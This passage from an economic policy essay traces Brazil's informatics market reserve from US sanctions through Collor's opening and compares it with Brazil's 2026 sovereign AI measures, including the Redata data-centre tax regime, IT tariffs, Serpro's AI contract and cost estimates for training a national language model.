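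Brazil made enough concessions that the United States suspended its planned sanctions in February 1988. Congress passed a software law that included copyright protection, and SEI withheld approval from Unitron's copy of the Macintosh. SEI also allowed MS-DOS version 3.3 but still barred version 3.2 and earlier, a concession that Tech Monitor called "unconvincing". Beck says the versions differed very little.

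American pressure made SEI less willing to refuse American proposals. It approved, for example, Texas Instruments' plan to invest $130 million in chip production. But the pressure also rallied nationalists, and one Brazilian computer executive called the US trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, the best ally the reserve could have had. The reserve outlasted the threat of tariffs by two years, so the threat was probably not the main reason it ended.

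### Collor's opening and the fate of the firms

Collor took office in March 1990 and began to dismantle the controls. Luzio and Greenstein report that buyers cut their purchases of Brazilian machines because they expected easier access to foreign ones. Beck reports that between 1989 and 1992, Brazilian-owned informatics firms lost 47 per cent of their sales and half of their jobs, and research spending in the whole sector fell by 67 per cent. Brazil was also going through a severe recession and hyperinflation, so opening the market caused only part of this decline.

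Several of the best-known firms survived in some form, usually with a foreign partner or owner.

| Firm | After the reserve |
|---|---|
| Elebra | Formed a joint venture with Digital, which owned 83% by 1993 |
| SID | Formed a PC venture with IBM, which raised its stake from 49% to 70% |
| Itautec | Made mid-sized computers for IBM and stayed under Brazilian control |
| Procomp | Sold to Diebold, an American maker of cash machines |
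| Cobra | Came under the control of Banco do Brasil, a state-controlled bank |

Defenders of the reserve can point out that multinationals wanted these firms as partners, while critics can point out that few of the firms could survive on their own. The defenders' best example is Itautec, which entered the industry in 1979 because of the reserve, became internationally competitive in bank automation, and began exporting cash machines to the United States and Europe in 2001. Beck gives its managers much of the credit, since many other firms had the same protection and failed.

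The evidence on skills is also mixed. The number of university-trained employees in informatics rose from about 4,000 in 1979 to 24,000 in 1989, which Beck considers a clear policy success. But Luzio and Greenstein report that many engineers lost their jobs after the opening, and that those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals. Their training still had some value, but they no longer did the design work that the reserve was meant to create.

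### What replaced the reserve

The informatics law of October 1991 moved the emphasis from Brazilian ownership to production in Brazil. According to Beck, it required companies to spend 5 per cent of their gross revenue on research. Two percentage points of this had to be spent on work involving universities, research institutes or programmes that the science ministry considered priorities. The manufacturers' association, which had lobbied for the reserve, now admitted IBM and Hewlett-Packard as members.

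In 1997 six Brazilian PC makers still supplied just over a quarter of branded PCs, and one of them, Itautec, ranked second to Compaq. But foreign-owned firms' share of information-technology sales rose from 48 per cent in 1996 to 66 per cent in 2000.

The new policy did not turn Brazil into a large exporter. In 2000 the country exported $317 million of informatics goods and imported $1,259 million. Components made up more than 60 per cent of the imports, because Brazil still had almost no microelectronics industry.

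The European Union and Japan also challenged the tax incentives at the World Trade Organization, and in December 2018 its Appellate Body upheld a finding that they discriminated against imported goods. A year later Brazil replaced the tax reductions with credits based on companies' research spending.

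## How far does the case apply to sovereign AI and compute policy?

The Brazilian case is most relevant to policies that make imported AI hardware scarce or expensive, because such policies raise costs for everyone who needs compute. It is less relevant to subsidies, public data centres and domestic models, which leave buyers free to choose foreign products. Brazil is now trying both kinds of policy. In February 2026 it raised import duties on IT goods, and in September it passed a tax break for data centres that import them.

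### Which current policies resemble the reserve?

The reserve denied buyers foreign products and judged suppliers by their owners' nationality. Few current policies go that far. The closest parallel is in China, where internet restrictions drove out Google and Yahoo and excluded Facebook (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, 2026). India is at the other end of the range, with a public programme of about $1.14 billion that invests in national compute and supports private firms building AI tools for Indian languages (Singh and Sengupta, *Sovereign AI*, 2025).

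| Policy | Effect on a buyer who wants foreign technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Import or market ban | Cannot buy it | China's exclusion of foreign internet firms |
| Local-content rule | Loses a benefit if a local product exists | Redata's test for "equivalent national production" |
| Tariff | Pays more | Brazil's duties of February 2026 |
| Procurement preference | No effect, unless the buyer is the state | Serpro's sovereignty requirements for its AI partner |
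| Subsidy | No effect, or pays less | Redata's tax suspensions |
| Public compute | Gains another option | India's national compute programme |

### Redata

Redata, Brazil's special tax regime for data centres, suspends import duty and several other federal taxes on data-centre equipment. The government issued it as a provisional measure in September 2025, but Congress let the measure lapse without a vote. A deputy reintroduced the text as a bill, and President Lula signed it as Law 15.504 in September 2026. The government expects to forgo about R$5.2 billion in 2026 and R$1 billion in each of the following two years, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026).

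Redata is in most respects the opposite of the reserve, since it makes foreign servers cheaper. In return, a data centre must use only renewable or low-emission electricity and offer at least a tenth of its capacity to customers in Brazil (The Brazilian Report, *Brazil's data center tax break is stuck in Brasília*, 2026). A data centre could therefore sell most of its capacity abroad and still qualify, so Redata may bring compute to Brazil without giving Brazilians much control over it.

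One clause does come from the tradition of the reserve. The lower house's version suspended import duty only for goods "sem similar nacional" (without a national similar), the test CAPRE applied in the 1970s. The Senate's rapporteur considered the term outdated and replaced it with "without equivalent national production". Queiroz (2026), in *Redata vai à sanção com mudanças que abrem disputas sobre importações*, points out that officials must still decide what counts as equivalent. The law firm BMA notes that local industry is also protected because the suspension of the tax on industrial products does not cover electronics from the Manaus free-trade zone.

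Suppose a Brazilian factory assembles servers around an AI chip that is two generations old. If officials ask only whether the server can train a model, it is equivalent to a new foreign one, just as Cobra's minicomputer was equivalent to a Hewlett-Packard because both could print invoices, but it is not equivalent if they compare the cost of a training run. Treating the two servers as equivalent would do less harm than such a decision did in the 1970s, because the importer would pay a duty instead of losing the right to import. But officials would again be making a technical judgement with a lot of money at stake.

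Nobody yet knows how they will decide. On 24 November 2026, The Brazilian Report reported that no data centre could use Redata because the government had not issued the decree it needs. Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026) reports that ministries were arguing over which energy sources should qualify, particularly natural gas. The most valuable tax suspensions expire on 31 December. *Antes de sanção, MDIC avisou que Redata teria efeitos limitados* (Ghirotto, Pupo and Fafá, 2026) reports that the industry ministry warned, before Lula signed the law, that the tax reform due in January 2027 would limit Redata's benefits.

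### The February 2026 duties

The tariff increase was more like the reserve. On 4 February 2026 the government's foreign-trade committee, Gecex (2026), raised duties on capital goods and on informatics and telecommunications equipment. According to EY (2026), the new rates were 7.2 per cent for products that had been duty-free, 12.6 per cent for an intermediate group and 20 per cent for the top group. Global Trade Alert's *Brazil* (2026) counts 893 products with higher duties.

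The industry ministry's reasons would have been familiar in the 1970s. MDIC's *Extrato da Nota Técnica 1433/2026* (2026) lists its aims as stopping imports from taking a growing share of the market and reducing Brazil's "structural external vulnerability." The list of goods includes glass photomasks, which chip factories use to print circuits. A duty on photomasks raises costs for any Brazilian chip maker, much as the local-content rules of the 1980s raised costs for Brazilian computer makers.

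Brasscom, an association of technology companies, complained that the increase contradicted Redata and sent investors a negative message (*Carta Aberta Redata*, 2026). On 27 February the government lowered the duty on 15 products, including smartphones and notebooks, back to 16 per cent and cut the duty on 105 capital and informatics goods to zero (Regfollower). A month later it suspended duties on 191 electronic products for four months (*Brazil's Gecex Implements 4-Month Zero-Tariff Policy on 191 IT Products*, 2026).

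The duty on an AI server therefore depends on its customs code and the exemptions in force, so the headline rates are a poor guide to what a data centre pays. The quick retreat also differs from the reserve, when import controls stayed in place even though users complained about computer prices for most of the 1980s.

### Serpro's sovereign AI contract

Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, held a public competition for a partner to build a national "sovereign AI" platform. MeetKai Brasil, a subsidiary of an American company, won. Under the 1984 law, its foreign ownership would have disqualified it from making computers for the reserved market.

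Serpro will provide the data centres and the sales force, and MeetKai will develop the language models. MeetKai will receive no fixed payment, only a share of the platform's revenue, which the partners estimate at R$31.4 million over five years. On 2 December 2026 the federal audit court unanimously lifted its September block on the contract, as Queiroz reports in *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on whether the selection was lawful. Its auditors had questioned 75 of the 85 points that MeetKai received for technical capacity, partly because some of the company's references belonged to its American parent.

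The court will also examine whether the platform depends on foreign models and whether it falls under the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even when the data is stored abroad. Serpro can't sell the platform until it approves a business plan that lists every third-party licence and includes a technical check of the sovereignty controls.

These tests are more useful than the reserve's ownership rule. A wholly Brazilian company could resell a foreign model that runs on a foreign cloud, while a foreign-owned company could install a model on Serpro's own machines and let Serpro inspect it. Ownership still matters, because a subsidiary of an American company may be subject to American law, but foreign ownership is only one of several ways to lose control.

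### Could Brazil train its own model?

Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, estimated what it would cost Brazil or Mexico to train a large model that is useful to government but behind the frontier. They took as their benchmark DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose developer lets anyone download the trained model. Training it takes about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The number of chips required is

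chips = operations ÷ (seconds of training × chip speed × share of that speed achieved in practice).

For Nvidia's H100 chip and a 90-day run, this is 3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (7.776 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.552), or about 350 chips. A longer run needs fewer chips, so a country that can wait can spend less on hardware. The study also priced the older and slower A100.

| Chip | Length of run | Chips | Published cost for Brazil | Cost with 16% duty |
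|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 90 days | 350 | $13.9m | $17.5m |
| H100 | 150 days | 210 | $8.4m | $10.5m |
| A100 | 90 days | 2,240 | $32.6m | $40.9m |
| A100 | 150 days | 1,344 | $19.7m | $24.7m |

The last column corrects the totals published by Malagon and colleagues, which are almost identical for Brazil and Mexico even though they assume a 16 per cent import duty in Brazil and none in Mexico. Applying their formula with the duty included gives the higher figures. These are all still below the $52 million that they consider affordable for a government, so their main conclusion still holds.

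The estimate covers only hardware and electricity. A real project would also need to pay for researchers, data, trial runs and a building, although it would own the chips afterwards. Because anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3 for free, the case for spending the money depends on what Brazil would gain from doing the training itself, such as skilled engineers, control over the training data and a model that officials can audit. Brazil's planners made a similar argument for designing minicomputers they could have imported.

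### What would a lag cost?

Brazilian PCs were typically three to five years behind in value for money. A similar lag in AI chips would be expensive. If the computation a dollar buys grows by a fraction g each year, a buyer L years behind pays (1 + g)^L times as much for the same work.

The two chips in the training study give a rough range for g. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, and at the study's prices the same computation costs 2.3 times as much on the older chip, which implies a gain of about 53 per cent a year. But the comparison assumes the H100 uses 8-bit numbers and the A100 uses 16-bit numbers, which are slower to process. With 16-bit numbers the H100 runs at about half the speed, and the gain falls to about 8 per cent a year. The table therefore covers a wide range of assumed rates.

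| Yearly gain in computation per dollar | Cost after a 3-year lag | Cost after a 5-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 2.2 times | 3.7 times |
| 50% | 3.4 times | 7.6 times |

If each year of lag raised the cost by 30 per cent, the hardware for the 90-day H100 run would cost $38 million with a three-year lag, up from $17.4 million. With a five-year lag it would cost $65 million, which is more than the study's ceiling for an affordable project.

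At the same rate of progress, a 20 per cent duty costs a buyer about as much as an eight-month lag. Brazil's current tariffs are therefore a much lighter burden than a repeat of the reserve would be, as long as buyers can still import the newest chips.

Even a light burden falls on every user, though, and Brazil was already expensive before the February increase. Queiroz reports that Brasscom, in its campaign for Redata, said taxes made investment in digital infrastructure up to 30 per cent more expensive than the international average. Brasscom's members would benefit from lower taxes, so the figure is better treated as an upper estimate.

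### Where the comparison breaks down

In the 1980s, a small Brazilian firm could buy standard chips, study IBM's manuals and build a working PC in a basement, but nobody can make a leading AI chip that way. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated the market is at each stage of production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and US competition authorities regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

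| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 9 |

A reserved market for AI chips would thus protect an industry that Brazil has no obvious way to start. A Brazilian firm could design a chip or assemble a server, but it would still depend on the same few foreign suppliers. Cloud services and models look more promising in the table, because they have more suppliers and presumably more room for a newcomer.

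Models are also far easier to obtain than UNIX was for the Brazilian engineers who wrote their own versions of it. A Brazilian university can download an open-weight model and adapt it. The developer can't take the copy back, but it can decline to release the next version. Singh and Sengupta warn that a model that starts out sovereign can become dependent on foreigners through updates and links to outside services. They think India has paid too little attention to this.

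The third difference is that a Brazilian company can now rent a foreign server over the internet, whereas one that wanted a cheap foreign PC in 1987 had to smuggle it in. Brazil already uses foreign servers on a large scale. Its deficit in computing and information services reached $7.9 billion in 2025, according to the Brasscom figures that Queiroz cites, and $4.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

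Many users can avoid a tariff on servers by using cloud services abroad, which limits the harm the tariff can do. This also limits how much the tariff protects Brazilian data centres, and the tariff may even drive their customers abroad. Users that must keep their data in Brazil, likely including public bodies, can't avoid it this way. They would be in much the same position as the ministries and large companies that could not buy from smugglers in the 1980s.

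### Protectionism or an abandoned opportunity?

In *Soberania digital no Brasil*, the Brazilian academics Silva, Zuffo and Lejbman (2026) describe the reserve as a rare opportunity that Brazil took but failed to sustain. From this, they argue that computing and semiconductors should become a "política de Estado", a policy that continues when governments change. They see new opportunities in RISC-V, an open processor architecture, in the chip factory CEITEC, and in a small plant at the University of São Paulo that costs about a tenth as much as a conventional one.

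The argument for continuity has some merit, since Cobra dropped its operating system, SOX, only a year after the system won international certification. But the makers of PC clones had protection for most of a decade and remained years behind, so more time alone would probably not have saved them. The São Paulo plant can make chips with 100-nanometre features, which are adequate for training engineers and for many simple devices but far too coarse for a leading AI chip.

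Tanner and colleagues, writing about sovereign AI in general, accept that governments have good reasons to want more control, including security and support for local languages. But they warn that sovereign AI can become a vehicle for protectionism and leave governments with expensive facilities that few people use. They also think almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chip maker TSMC, all of which benefit from open markets. Akimitsu's figures nevertheless support Tanner and colleagues, at least on chips.

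Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, is more concerned with the effect on other countries. She argues that local-content rules, and incentives that exclude foreign firms, may breach trade rules and reduce trust between governments. She also finds that AI nationalism mostly seems to help countries that already have the biggest technology firms, which is discouraging for Brazil. The United States has objected to other countries' data rules and warned that AI regulation could distort trade. In 1987, Brazilian exporters lost orders after the United States merely threatened tariffs.

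The best theoretical case for intervention comes from Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*. They study goods that become more valuable as more people use them. Each buyer ignores the benefit to other users, so people buy too little, and a government can improve matters by encouraging wider use. In their model, two countries subsidise their own firms' research, and the importing country can also tax the foreign firm's sales. The price of the home firm's product is

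price = base demand + quality − (1 − b) × home sales − m × foreign sales.

Here b is the strength of the network effect and m measures how easily the foreign product can replace the home one. When b is small, the policies do more harm than good overall. When b is intermediate, the importing country gains more than the exporter loses. Both countries gain only when b is large and the products are weak substitutes or complements.

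The Brazilian PC industry fits this last case badly, because a clone is by design a close substitute for the original. A Portuguese-language legal assistant that runs on imported chips would fit better. Even then, the model gives little support to a new market reserve, because the best tax on the foreign product tends to fall as the network effect gets stronger, and can become a subsidy for imports.

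### Insurance against being cut off

Supporters of sovereign AI can accept every cost estimate so far and still argue that autonomy is worth it because it insures a country against losing access altogether. Akimitsu gives this argument an economic basis. Inputs like gallium make up so little of a chip's cost that a higher price hardly matters, but a chip maker that can't get any has to stop production. Tanner and colleagues report that export controls have pushed governments to develop their own capabilities. The Brazilian Navy had the same worry about depending on British computers for its frigates.

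Insurance can still cost too much. A policy is worth buying for this purpose if

yearly cost < chance of a cut-off each year × damage from a cut-off × share of the damage that the policy prevents.

Redata is expected to cost an average of R$2.4 billion a year over its first three years. Suppose its only benefit were insurance against a cut-off that would do R$100 billion of damage, and that it would prevent half of that damage (both figures are invented). Redata would then pay for itself if the chance of a cut-off were above 4.8 per cent a year, or about one cut-off every 21 years.

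To replace the invented figures, Brazil would need to know which hospitals, banks and ministries would stop working without foreign AI services, and how long they would take to switch. It would also need to estimate the risk of a nearly complete embargo, since milder controls might not matter much. For example, Malagon and colleagues assume an American limit of 50,000 advanced chips per country, far more than the 2,240 in their largest cluster.

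The share of damage prevented is the easiest of the three to overestimate. The reserve would have given Brazil only partial protection, because its computer makers relied on imported chips. Similarly, a Brazilian data centre full of Nvidia chips could keep running after an embargo but could not replace chips that failed. The government could test this by running an essential service for a month without any foreign supplier. It should also compare the result with the protection offered by cheaper precautions, such as spare chips, contracts with several suppliers and stored copies of open-weight models, because only the additional protection is worth paying for.
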